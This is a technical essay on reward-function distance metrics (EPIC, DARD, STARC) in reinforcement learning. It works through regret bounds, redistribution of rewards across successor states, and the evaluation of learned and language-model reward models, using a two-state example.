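In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, a halved distance of 0 means that two rewards order policies the same way, and a distance of 1 means that they order them the opposite way. The distance is 0.5 if one reward ranks all policies equally and the other doesn't. These interpretations agree with the table.

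The same passage also says that approximately orthogonal rewards are about 0.5 apart, and that almost all reward functions are close to this distance from each other. These values don't follow from the paper's definition, under which orthogonal rewards are √2/2, or about 0.71, apart. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° and a correlation of 0.5. The description would be correct if the distance were the angle divided by 180°.

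The claim that most pairs are near one middle value still holds for large environments, but that value should be 0.71, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With 32 states and 4 actions, canonical rewards have 96 dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so roughly two thirds of random pairs would have a halved distance between 0.67 and 0.74. The two-state example has only two dimensions, so random angles are spread evenly between 0° and 180°.

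The missing factor of two also affects that paper's condition for changes that move a reward by at most ε, because the proof treats the halved distance as the full one. For small ε, the stated condition allows changes of up to about ε times the size of the canonical reward, while the definition allows about 2ε times that size. The paper's theorems about wrong discount factors and transition functions use a distance of 0.5 as a threshold, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal. Rewards at that distance still agree to a fair extent, so the description is wrong, but correcting it doesn't affect the theorems.

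In a large environment, a reward model at a halved distance of 0.7 from the true reward is about as close as a random reward would be. A model at 0.5 may be considerably better than a random reward, or it may have learned nothing and rank all policies equally. To find out which, we have to check whether its canonical reward is zero before normalizing.

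## What does a small distance guarantee about regret?

Under EPIC, a distance of zero means that two rewards differ only by shaping and scaling. Under a STARC metric, it means that they rank all policies the same way. But a learned reward is rarely at distance zero from the true one, so we also need to know how much value an agent can lose when the distance is 0.1 or 0.01.

### EPIC's bound

Gleave and colleagues answer this for optimal policies in their Theorem 4.9. Let π_A be optimal for R_A and π_B optimal for R_B, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Then

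J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC(R_A,R_B) / (1 − γ).

The left-hand side is the regret under R_A of optimizing R_B. On the right, we can read ‖R_A‖₂ as the root-mean-square reward over the coverage distribution D. K measures how well D covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. It must be large enough that, at every time step, each policy's probability of making any given transition is at most K times that transition's weight in D. If D leaves out a transition that one of the policies makes, no K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply. Similarly, the Mirage reward had a tiny EPIC distance under expert coverage because the expert almost never went where that reward was wrong.

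With a uniform D, K is at most |S|²|A|, because no probability exceeds 1. This holds for any transition function, so the guarantee extends to untested environments. But the guarantee is very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, K can be as large as 4,096, and the factor multiplying ‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC is then about 1.3 million. To guarantee a regret below ‖R_A‖₂, roughly one step's worth of reward, the distance would have to be under 0.0000008. A coverage distribution closer to the transitions that the optimal policies produce gives a smaller K, but finding those policies requires the policy optimization that EPIC is meant to avoid.

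The factor 16 is the product of 2, 2 and 4. If two rewards differ by δ on average over D, the value of either optimal policy changes by at most Kδ/(1 − γ) from one reward to the other, and the regret is at most twice that. The average difference is no larger than the root-mean-square difference, which for standardized rewards is twice the EPIC distance. Undoing the standardization multiplies the bound by the size of the canonical reward C(R_A), which is a sum of four terms, each no larger than R_A, so it is at most four times the size of R_A.

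That last step assumes that D draws s, a and s' independently from D_S, D_A and D_S. Gleave and colleagues also recommend leaving impossible transitions out of D, because this lowers K, but the step can then fail. In the two-room example from the section on DARD, G gives a reward of 1 for stay and 0 for switch. Suppose we add 1,000 to both G and −G for the impossible transition of choosing stay in room 2 and ending up in room 1. If D contains only the four possible transitions, with equal weights, the EPIC distance between the two new rewards is about 0.0036. For an agent that starts in each room with probability 1/2, K is 2 and the bound is 0.16. The true regret is 2, because always staying is optimal for one reward and always switching is optimal for the other. The bound holds again if ‖R_A‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared rewards over all transitions, including impossible ones,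 but it is then about 230.

Gleave and colleagues prove a similar bound for continuous spaces when rewards change no faster than a fixed rate. This bound replaces K with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn D into the distribution of a policy's transitions.

### Regret as a share of what policies can achieve

Skalse and colleagues extend EPIC's bound in their Theorem 3. Their version covers every pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), which is useful because training often stops before it finds an optimal policy. The same constant holds for all transition functions and starting distributions.

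They object, however, to measuring the loss against ‖R₁‖₂, and define soundness on a different scale. A pseudometric d is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂).

So U times the distance is an upper bound on normalized regret. The range is a factor on the right side of the inequality because it is zero when all policies have the same value, so we couldn't divide by it in that case.

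Skalse and colleagues prefer this scale because ‖R₁‖₂ can be very large even if policies have little influence on the return. If an agent loses ε and the range of returns across policies is barely larger than ε, the agent has lost almost everything there was to gain, however small ε is compared with ‖R₁‖₂. This argument is convincing for rewards in arbitrary units. If reward stands for money, a normalized regret of 1 could amount to a few pennies, so the absolute loss is worth knowing too.

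Soundness is a strict requirement because it covers all pairs of policies. In the two-state example, suppose the true reward is positive only for action a in x, while the learned reward is positive and equal for a in either state. Always taking a is optimal under both. But under the learned reward, taking a only in x has the same value as taking a only in y, and switching from the first policy to the second loses the whole range of policy values under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive metrics.

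### A redistribution that grows

The reward for action a is 1 ± 2 under R₂ and −1 ± 2 under R₃, with the plus sign for reaching x. If we replace the 2 in both rewards with k, as in the section on EPIC, the policy values stay the same. Optimizing R₃ therefore still loses the full range of policy values under R₂, which is 2.

The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 1/√(2k² + 1) under uniform coverage. A policy that always takes the same action makes each of its four transitions with probability 1/4, twice its weight in D, so K = 2. The norm ‖R₂‖₂ is √((k² + 1)/2).

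| k | EPIC distance | ‖R₂‖₂ | EPIC's bound on regret | Actual regret | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 45.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 33.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 7.11 | 32.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 70.7 | 32.0 | 2 | 1 |

EPIC's own bound still holds because ‖R₂‖₂ grows as fast as the distance shrinks. The product of ‖R₂‖₂ and the distance approaches 1/2, so the bound never falls below 32, which is sixteen times the largest possible regret. Soundness would require a constant U that is at least √(2k² + 1) for every k, and no such constant exists.

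Theorem 4 in the STARC paper states that EPIC is not sound in any environment, and neither is any similar metric whose canonicalization removes only shaping. The growing-k construction proves this. If R is a reward that doesn't give all policies the same value and Z is any nonzero redistribution, then R + kZ and −R + kZ rank policies in opposite orders for every k. Their canonical forms are kC(Z) + C(R) and kC(Z) − C(R), and C(Z) isn't zero because Z isn't shaping. As k grows, the distance between the two normalized forms goes to zero. The argument also works in deterministic environments, where Z changes rewards only on impossible transitions.

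Skalse and colleagues leave open whether DARD has a regret bound, but they worry that some pairs of rewards might have a bounded DARD distance and unbounded regret. The two-state example rules out such a bound for normalized regret. DARD and EPIC give the same distances there, so the DARD distance between R₂ and R₃ is also 1/√(2k² + 1). This distance goes to zero while the normalized regret stays at 1, so DARD is not sound in this environment.

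DARD has a regret bound in terms of ‖R₁‖₂ if D gives every transition some weight. Its transformation is linear, and the section on DARD shows that it maps only shaping terms to zero. The same argument shows that any reward it maps to a constant, which the Pearson distance would also ignore, is a shaping term. Some linear map therefore turns the transformed reward, minus its mean, back into a shaped version of the original, and a linear map on a finite-dimensional space stretches distances by at most a constant factor. The rest of the proof is the same as for EPIC, except that this constant depends on the transition model.

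### Why STARC metrics are sound

STARC metrics assign R₂ and R₃ the maximum distance for every k, because averaging over next states removes k before normalization. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that all STARC metrics are sound. Let j₁ and j₂ be the policy values under the standardized versions of R₁ and R₂, and let d be the distance. The proof has four steps.

1. If two rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, the value of any policy differs by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). On a finite-dimensional space, all norms agree up to constant factors. So there is a constant B such that j₁ and j₂ differ by at most Bd for every policy.
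2. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then j₁(π₁) ≤ j₂(π₁) + Bd ≤ j₂(π₂) + Bd ≤ j₁(π₂) + 2Bd.
3. Multiplying by n(c(R₁)) undoes the normalization, and canonicalization only shifts all policy values by the same constant. Hence J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 2B · n(c(R₁)) · d.
4. The range of policy values is itself a norm on canonical rewards, so n(c(R₁)) is at most some constant B' times the range. This gives soundness with U = 2BB'.

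The first three steps also work for EPIC, but the fourth doesn't. EPIC's canonical form of R₂ has size √(k²/2 + 1/4), which grows without limit as k increases, while the range stays at 2.

### The bound from below

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A distance that is 1 when two rewards order policies differently and 0 otherwise is sound with U = 1, but it treats a tiny error like a complete reversal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* aims for a distance that is small if and only if it would be safe to optimize the learned reward. Soundness ensures that optimizing is safe when the distance is small, but ensuring that the distance is small whenever optimizing is safe requires a lower bound on regret.

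Skalse and colleagues call d complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂).

The definition also requires d to be zero if each of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. The inequality doesn't constrain d in that case, because both sides are zero.

Theorem 2 shows that all STARC metrics are complete. The proof is geometric. If two rewards R₁ and R₂ are at distance d, the angle between their canonical forms is at least a constant times d. Projecting them onto the directions in which occupancy measures vary reduces this angle by at most a constant factor. The set of occupancy measures contains a ball, so it also contains a circle around the ball's centre in the plane of the two projected rewards. Two opposite points on this circle have the same value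 under R₂, but their values under R₁ differ by an amount proportional to the sine of the angle between the projected rewards.

In the two-state example, the circle has diameter 1 and lies inside the unit square of points (p, q). For the variant of R₁ in which a earns 3 in y, this step gives a normalized regret of 0.32, close to the true worst case of 1/3. The published proof uses the same step for all angles, but when the rewards are exactly opposite, the step changes neither the value under R₁ nor the value under R₂. For angles above 90°, we can repair the proof by stepping straight along R₁'s direction instead, because this raises the value under R₁ and lowers it under R₂.

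EPIC is not complete. In the two-state example, R₁ and R₂ have the same policy order under one transition function, but their EPIC distance is 0.577. Theorem 5 gives two rewards that have the same policy order under every transition function and starting distribution but a positive EPIC distance. Both are zero except when the agent takes a in x. The first is then 1 if the agent stays in x and 0.1 if it reaches y, and the second is 0.1 if the agent stays in x and 1 if it reaches y.

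Under any dynamics, taking a in x has a positive expected reward and everything else earns nothing. A policy's value is therefore a positive multiple of the discounted number of times it takes a in x, and both rewards rank policies by that count. The ratio between the two values depends on the dynamics. Values under the first reward are ten times those under the second if a always keeps the agent in x, and a tenth of those if a always leads to y. The EPIC distance is zero only if shaping and a single scaling factor turn one reward into the other on all transitions, which is impossible here. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.5 and uniform distributions, the EPIC distance is 0.74, slightly more than the distance between two uncorrelated rewards. The example works with any positive number other than 1 in place of 0.1.

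This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ng and colleagues that only shaping is safe under all dynamics, because their theorem concerns changes that are safe for every reward. Changing the first reward into the second leaves its optimal policies the same, but the same change would alter the optimal policies for some other reward.

Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that EPIC doesn't bound regret from below, but argue that no reward distance can in arbitrary environments. They describe an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so all policies have the same expected return and regret is always zero. This requires rewards that don't depend on the action. In the two-state example, the next state is also random whatever the agent does, yet policies range in value from 0 to 2 because actions a and b have different rewards. When rewards don't depend on the action, the argument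 is correct for any distance that doesn't depend on the dynamics. Such a distance must be large for two rewards that favor opposite states if the agent can choose where to go, but it then overstates the regret in an environment where the agent can't. STARC metrics avoid this problem because their distances depend on the environment.

The reply doesn't explain the pair in Theorem 5, whose regret is zero in every environment. A distance that ignores the dynamics could also be zero for this pair. But if we replace the 0.1 with smaller and smaller numbers, the rewards approach a pair in which one reward is given only for staying in x and the other only for reaching y. These two are not equivalent, because if a always leads to y, the first gives no reward. The distance would have to be zero for them as well or jump at the limit.

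### What the constants hide

Two pseudometrics that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Let d₁ be complete with constant L₁ and d₂ sound with constant U₂. The worst normalized regret is at least L₁d₁ and at most U₂d₂, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) · d₂. Swapping d₁ and d₂ gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues prove this as Proposition 7 and conclude that we shouldn't expect to improve significantly on STARC metrics.

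This conclusion holds only up to the constants, which depend on the environment and can be large. Suppose we change the two-state example so that the agent starts in y with probability 0.01, and every move leads to y with the same probability. The true reward pays 1 for action a in either state, so J = 1.98p + 0.02q. One learned reward pays for a only in x, and another only in y. Both are at 45° to the true reward, so the STARC metric that uses VAL and L2 norms gives them the same distance, on a scale from 0 to 2:

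| Learned reward | VAL with L2 norms | Range-based distance | Worst normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for a only in x | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Pays for a only in y | 0.77 | 1.98 | 0.99 |

The L2 norm gives both states equal weight, although the agent spends 99 per cent of its time in x. Even a very small distance can allow high regret. If the true reward is 1 for a in y and 0 otherwise, a learned reward that adds 0.01 for a in x is only 0.01 away, but it allows a normalized regret of 0.99. For this metric and environment, U is therefore at least 99 and L at most about 0.013. The gap between U and L would be wider if the agent visited y less often.

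The range-based distance in the table avoids this. Skalse and colleagues suggest the range of policy values for the normalization step, and their definition also lets us use it for the final measurement. We divide each canonical reward by its range, subtract one result from the other, and take the range of policy values under the difference. Let j₁ and j₂ now be the policy values after this division. If j₂(π₂) ≥ j₂(π₁), then

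j₁(π₁) − j₁(π₂) ≤ [j₁(π₁) − j₂(π₁)] − [j₁(π₂) − j₂(π₂)] ≤ d,

so U = 1 in every environment.

The worst normalized regret is also at least d/2. Let π and π' be policies for which j₁ − j₂ differs by exactly d, and let g = j₂(π) − j₂(π'), so that j₁(π) − j₁(π') = d + g. A mixture of two policies is a policy whose occupancy measure is a weighted average of theirs. If g ≤ 0, the first mixture combines π with the best policy under R₁, and the second combines π' with the worst, both with weights in the ratio 1 to |g|. R₂ ranks the second mixture at least as high as the first, but replacing the first with the second lowers j₁ by d/(1 + |g|), which is at least d/2 because |g| is at most 1. If g > 0, mixing π with the worst policy under R₂ and π' with the best gives the same bound.

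With this metric, a distance of 0.1 means that the worst normalized regret is between 0.05 and 0.1 in any environment. But computing the distance requires the best and worst policies under each of the two rewards and under their difference. In a large environment that means training six policies, and Gleave and colleagues introduced reward distances to avoid policy training.

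## What does redistribution do to the evaluation of learned reward models?

A reward model that fits its training data perfectly can differ from the true reward only in ways the data do not determine. If the data determine the reward of every possible transition, the model contains no possible-successor redistribution, so EPIC's sensitivity to it is harmless. When the data do not rule out such redistribution, two models can both fit perfectly and still be almost any EPIC distance apart.

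### What demonstrations and comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues worked out what can be learned about a reward from several kinds of data, given unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce the data. For demonstrations, they considered three kinds of demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s,a)), where A* is the action's advantage under an optimal policy and a higher β means fewer mistakes. A maximum causal entropy (MCE) demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

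All three kinds of demonstrator respond only to expected rewards, so their behaviour can't reveal redistribution of either kind. In the two-state example with β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a about 73 per cent of the time under both R₁ and R₂, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two. Under R₃, it takes a about 27 per cent of the time. An MCE demonstrator behaves the same way here, because the next state doesn't depend on the action.

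Boltzmann-rational and MCE policies determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Their action frequencies show how much better one action is than another. If a policy chooses a with probability 0.73 and b with probability 0.27, the advantage of a over b is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Skalse and Abate conclude that a reward learned by fitting such a policy perfectly is at STARC distance 0 from the true reward.

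An optimal policy shows which actions are best, but not by how much. In the two-state example, always taking a is optimal whether its advantages in x and y are 1 and 0.01 or 0.01 and 1. The STARC distance between these two rewards is 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the learner observes only trajectories, it also gets little information about states that an optimal agent never visits. The rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they don't make those states worth visiting.

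Comparisons work differently because the labeller judges what happened, rather than the average of what might have happened. Suppose someone compares two fragments of behaviour and prefers the one with return G₁ to the one with return G₂ with probability

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

In two one-step fragments, the agent takes a in x, reaching x in the first and y in the second. Under R₁ both fragments earn 1, so with β = 1 the labeller chooses each half the time. Under R₂ they earn 3 and −1, and the labeller chooses the first in 98 per cent of comparisons. The change from R₁ to R₂ is a possible-successor redistribution, and it is immediately visible in the preference data.

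Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Their proof compares a one-step fragment with an empty one, whose return is 0. If the labeller prefers the one-step fragment with probability P, the reward of its transition is ln(P/(1 − P))/β. Real labellers never judge empty fragments, but comparisons between single transitions still determine all these rewards up to a shared additive constant.

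The following table summarizes the results for a decision process in which the agent can reach every state:

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect | Detects possible-successor redistribution? | STARC distance after a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-function of a policy | Redistribution | No | 0 |
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No | 0 or more |
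| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | Shaping and redistribution | No | 0 |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with potential 0 at every start; impossible-transition changes | Yes | 0 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible-transition changes | Yes | 0 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every start; impossible-transition changes | Yes | 0 |
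| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Scaling and impossible-transition changes, and sometimes more | Only if it changes a ranking | 0 or more |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two returns are. Noiseless comparisons give only an order, which may not be enough when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent chooses once between b, which earns 0, and a, which earns 3 or −1 with equal probability. A labeller who never makes mistakes ranks the outcomes 3, 0, −1. Replacing −1 with −5 leaves this ranking unchanged, but the average reward for a falls from 1 to −1, so b becomes the better choice.

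Combining sources can remove some of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Q-values, which redistribution doesn't change, and episode returns, which some kinds of shaping don't change. A change to the reward leaves both the same only if it acts as shaping on all possible transitions and has expected value zero for every state and action. As the count of dimensions showed, no shaping term except zero meets the second condition, so the only changes left undetected are those to the rewards of impossible transitions.

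### A perfect model that ignores the next state

A model's inputs can also cause redistribution. Suppose the true reward is R₂, and a model that receives only the state and action learns from numerical reward labels by minimizing squared error. For action a in state x, half the labels are 3 and half are −1, so the best single prediction is their mean, 1. With enough data, the model converges to R₁ and ranks every policy correctly.

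EPIC and DARD both give this model a distance of 0.577 from the true reward. The usual test on held-out data also makes the model look poor. Its mean squared error is 2 and the labels have a variance of 2.25, so it explains only 11 per cent of the variance. The other 89 per cent comes from the random next state and has nothing to do with the quality of the model.

A worse model can get better scores. Suppose a second model also receives the next state, but its reward for action a is always 1.1 too low. It gives 1.9 for reaching x and −2.1 for reaching y, an average of −0.1, so it ranks b above a and reverses the policy order:

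| Model | Mean squared error | EPIC and DARD distance | STARC distance (0 to 1) | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and action only (R₁) | 2 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 |
| With next state, but 1.1 too low for a | 0.605 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone choosing between these models by test error, EPIC or DARD would choose the second and end up with the worst policy.

The remedy is to average the true reward over next states before comparing, as the outer expectation in VAL does. With a simulator, we can estimate this average by drawing several next states for each action, but it may take many draws. If we average n draws of R₂ separately for each transition in the comparison, the Pearson distance to R₁ falls from 0.577 at n = 1 to 0.36 at n = 10 and 0.14 at n = 100. The remaining distance comes from sampling noise but could be mistaken for a difference between the rewards.

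Training the same restricted model on comparisons is riskier. Suppose labellers with β = 1 compare single transitions and the true reward is R₂. They prefer a transition with action a to one with action b 95 per cent of the time if a led to x and 27 per cent if it led to y, or 61 per cent overall. A model that can't distinguish x from y fits the 61 per cent rate with a reward of about 0.45 for a, instead of the expected reward of 1, though it still orders the policies correctly.

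The model can rank the actions wrongly when the loss is rarer and larger. Suppose a earns 1 nine times in ten and −50 otherwise, an average of −4.1. Transitions with a now win about 66 per cent of comparisons with b, because each bad outcome loses at most one comparison, however bad it is. The fitted reward for a is about 0.65, so the model prefers an action that is much worse on average. If a always earned −4.1, it would win fewer than 2 per cent of comparisons and the model would rank it correctly. These two true rewards differ only by redistribution, but the rewards learned from them rank policies in opposite orders. A model that received the next state could learn the rewards of 1 and −50 separately and avoid the problem.

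### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

The results on demonstrations assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator chooses actions. People are not exactly optimal, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximizing, so the assumptions behind any algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour are always somewhat wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a STARC metric to measure how far the inferred reward can be from the true reward because of these errors.

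Suppose the demonstrator turns rewards into policies by a rule g, while the algorithm assumes a rule f. The algorithm observes the policy g(R*), where R* is the demonstrator's reward, and infers a reward R_h with f(R_h) = g(R*). The rule f is ε-robust to g if the distance between R_h and R* is at most ε in every such case. The definition also requires that the error be at most ε when f is the true rule, that f be able to produce every policy that g produces, and that f and g differ.

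The distance has to ignore redistribution, because redistribution can't be inferred from a Boltzmann-rational policy. If EPIC were the distance, the algorithm would fail the definition for every ε below 1, even if its assumptions were exactly right. With a STARC metric, any remaining error comes from the wrong assumptions.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity* gives an exact condition for Boltzmann-rational and MCE rules. The algorithm tolerates a different rule g, with error at most ε, if and only if a demonstrator following g acts as if she were following the assumed rule for a reward within distance ε of her own.

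A wrong β satisfies this condition exactly. A demonstrator with β = 1 chooses action a 73 per cent of the time under R₁. An algorithm that assumes β = 2 infers that the advantage of a is 0.5 instead of 1, which is only a change of scale.

Most of the other results are negative. One concerns small errors in the observed policy, which can arise because the sample is finite. If the rule that turns rewards into policies is continuous, then even a very small policy error doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is less than the maximum distance of 1 from the true reward. For example, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses a 50.25 per cent of the time if a is worth 0.01 more than b, and 49.75 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. These nearly identical policies come from rewards that rank policies in opposite orders.

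Considering only rewards of a certain size, as measured by the raw L2 norm, does not rule out such cases, because a reward with a large norm can be close to zero after redistribution. Suppose a earns 2.01 for reaching x and −1.99 for reaching y under one reward, and 1.99 and −2.01 under another. Both rewards have a norm of about 4, but their expected rewards for a are 0.01 and −0.01.

Restricting the norm of the canonical reward works better. If the norm must lie between two positive bounds, the possible canonical rewards form a closed and bounded set. Boltzmann-rational and MCE rules map these rewards continuously to policies, and no two rewards map to the same policy. The inverse is therefore also continuous, so a small enough error in the policy causes only a small error in the reward. This restriction amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is neither nearly indifferent nor nearly perfect,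 which may be reasonable for a task she has chosen to demonstrate.

The algorithm may also use the wrong transition function. Suppose the demonstrator has reward R₁ in the two-state example, but the algorithm assumes that every move leads to x with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. It searches for rewards that make a worth 1 more than b on average. One candidate gives 99 for reaching x after a, −101 for reaching y after a, and 0 for b. Under the assumed probabilities, the average for a is 0.51 × 99 − 0.49 × 101 = 1, so the candidate fits perfectly. Under the true probabilities, the average for a is −1, which puts the candidate at the maximum STARC distance from R₁.

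*Quantifying the Sensitivity* proves that something similar can happen for any two different transition functions, however close, so a rule that is unaffected by redistribution can't guarantee an error below 0.5 when the assumed transition function is wrong. The same holds for a wrong discount factor, with shaping in place of redistribution, if actions have any influence on the next state. Suppose an agent can reach a goal directly or through an intermediate state, and the algorithm assumes γ = 0.9. The algorithm can't detect a change to the reward that adds 90 for entering the intermediate state and subtracts 100 for leaving it. If the true discount factor is 0.89, this change raises the value of the detour by 1, and a larger change of the same kind can reverse the agent's choice.

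These are worst cases that depend on extreme rewards. If every reward in the two-state example lies between −3 and 3, an error of one percentage point in the transition probability changes the average for a by at most 0.06, and the policy order remains correct. Redistribution errors cannot occur in a reward model that depends only on state and action. The paper suggests restricting the set of rewards in a similar way, but warns that the set must contain the true reward. It also suggests a probabilistic version of the definition, which would measure how likely a large error is.

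### Scoring a reward against human rankings

EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a reference reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar reward models, which doesn't require a reference, but the groups depend on the metric. Several models trained on the same demonstrations may be equivalent but far apart under EPIC, because the demonstrations don't determine how reward is redistributed across successor states. A STARC metric would group these models together.

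Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the reference reward with a person's ranking. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares this ranking with the one that a reward function produces. The items can be single trajectories, ranked by return, or probability distributions over trajectories, ranked by expected return. For each pair that the person has compared, the reward either agrees (P pairs), disagrees (Q pairs), or one of the two rankings has a tie. With X₀ pairs tied only under the reward and Y₀ tied only for the person, the coefficient is

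(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

This is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

In the paper's driving example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. A person would probably rank it below. If so, the two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

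Muslimani and colleagues prove that positive scaling and constant shifts of returns never change the coefficient. Potential shaping is guaranteed to leave it unchanged if and only if the two items in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Their theorems do not cover redistribution, but the proof that redistribution preserves policy values also works for any trajectory distribution that draws each next state with the environment's true probabilities, regardless of what happened earlier. Every policy produces such a distribution, even one that remembers the past, so redistribution does not change the coefficient if people rank whole policies. Changing the reward on impossible transitions also leaves the coefficient unchanged if the items contain only possible transitions, because the coefficient depends only on the rewards of transitions in the items.

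A single trajectory in a random environment doesn't satisfy the condition, because it fixes outcomes that no policy could guarantee. Suppose someone with reward R₂ ranks three trajectories that start in x. The agent takes a and reaches x every time in the first, takes a and reaches y every time in the second, and takes b every time in the third. Their returns are 6, −2 and 0 under R₂, and 2, 2 and 0 under R₁. Under R₃ they are 2, −6 and 0, which is the same order as under R₂. If the same person ranks three policies instead (always a, a random action, always b), the scores change completely:

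| Reward under evaluation | Coefficient from three trajectories | Coefficient from three policies |
|---|---|---|
| R₁, equivalent to R₂ | 0 | 1 |
| R₃, opposite to R₂ | 1 | −1 |

I chose these trajectories for their extreme luck, so ordinary samples should be fairer.

They are only slightly fairer. With a very large sample, half from always taking a and half from always taking b, the coefficient is about 0.41 for R₁ and 0.33 for R₃. These values are limits, so collecting more trajectories doesn't help. Under R₂, a quarter of the trajectories from the best policy have a lower return than those from the worst. R₃ ranks lucky and unlucky runs of the best policy exactly as R₂ does.

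This problem disappears in deterministic environments because a policy can produce any possible trajectory with certainty. In random environments, people would have to judge a policy from many of its trajectories at once, which is harder than comparing two video clips.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small grid world. The agent has to find food and water, and becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. All participants saw a ranking of 12 individual trajectories, which the researchers had generated from the task's own performance measure. With only the reward functions and this ranking, participants picked the reward function that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they did so 93 per cent of the time and reported a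 lower workload. This is good evidence that the coefficient is useful in practice, although the sample is small and the reported workload excludes the time needed to produce a ranking. The study did not test redistribution.

### Language-model reward models

Reward models, usually learned from people's comparisons of answers, also guide the training of language models. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), each action has only one possible next state, which is the text with that token added. Possible-successor redistribution therefore can't occur while the model is writing, and only impossible-transition changes remain.

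The comparison is even simpler for reward models that score complete answers to a single prompt. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the episode then ends. Shaping adds the same constant to every score for a given prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between answers to that prompt. VAL removes the constant by subtracting the prompt's average score. The distance between two reward models can then be computed from the correlation between their remaining scores.

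User replies and tool results make successor-state redistribution possible again, because the language model doesn't control them. Suppose a coding agent submits patches to an unreliable test suite. Half the patches pass 80 per cent of the time, and the other half pass 20 per cent of the time. One reward model gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Another scores each patch before the test, giving its correct probability of passing, 0.8 or 0.2. The two have the same expected reward for every patch, so they rank all policies for writing patches the same way. But their scores have a correlation of only 0.6, and so a Pearson distance of 0.45. Averaging the first model's scores over repeated tests of the same patch would bring the distance towards 0.

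Little published work appears to apply EPIC, DARD or STARC to language-model reward models, even in 2025 and 2026, and Muslimani and colleagues place language-model alignment outside the scope of their paper. It is therefore unknown how much of the disagreement between reward models for long conversations or tool use comes from redistribution.

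## Should a metric ignore redistribution if the environment may change?

A redistribution keeps each action's expected reward the same under one transition function, but generally not under others. A STARC distance of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that two rewards are equivalent in an environment with different dynamics. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of an expert demonstrating how to bake a cake. If the agent will work in the same kitchen, any reward that leads to the right behaviour there is good enough. Another kitchen may offer options that the demonstrations didn't cover, and two rewards that led to the same behaviour in the first kitchen may rank those options differently.

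In the two-state example, this failure can be abrupt. Suppose action a now leads to x with probability t and to y with probability 1 − t, from either state, while b still leads to each state half the time. The expected reward for a is then 1 under R₁, 4t − 1 under R₂ and 4t − 3 under R₃, and b still earns 0. With STARC distances on a scale from 0 to 1:

| t | a under R₁ | a under R₂ | a under R₃ | STARC, R₁ to R₂ | STARC, R₂ to R₃ |
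|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (original) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

When a always leads to y (t = 0), a is still better under R₁, but b is better under R₂, and optimizing R₂ when R₁ is the true reward loses the whole range of policy values. The EPIC distances under uniform coverage are 0.577 and 1/3 in every row because they don't depend on t. EPIC places R₂ closer to R₃ than to R₁, which is wrong in the original environment but right at t = 0.

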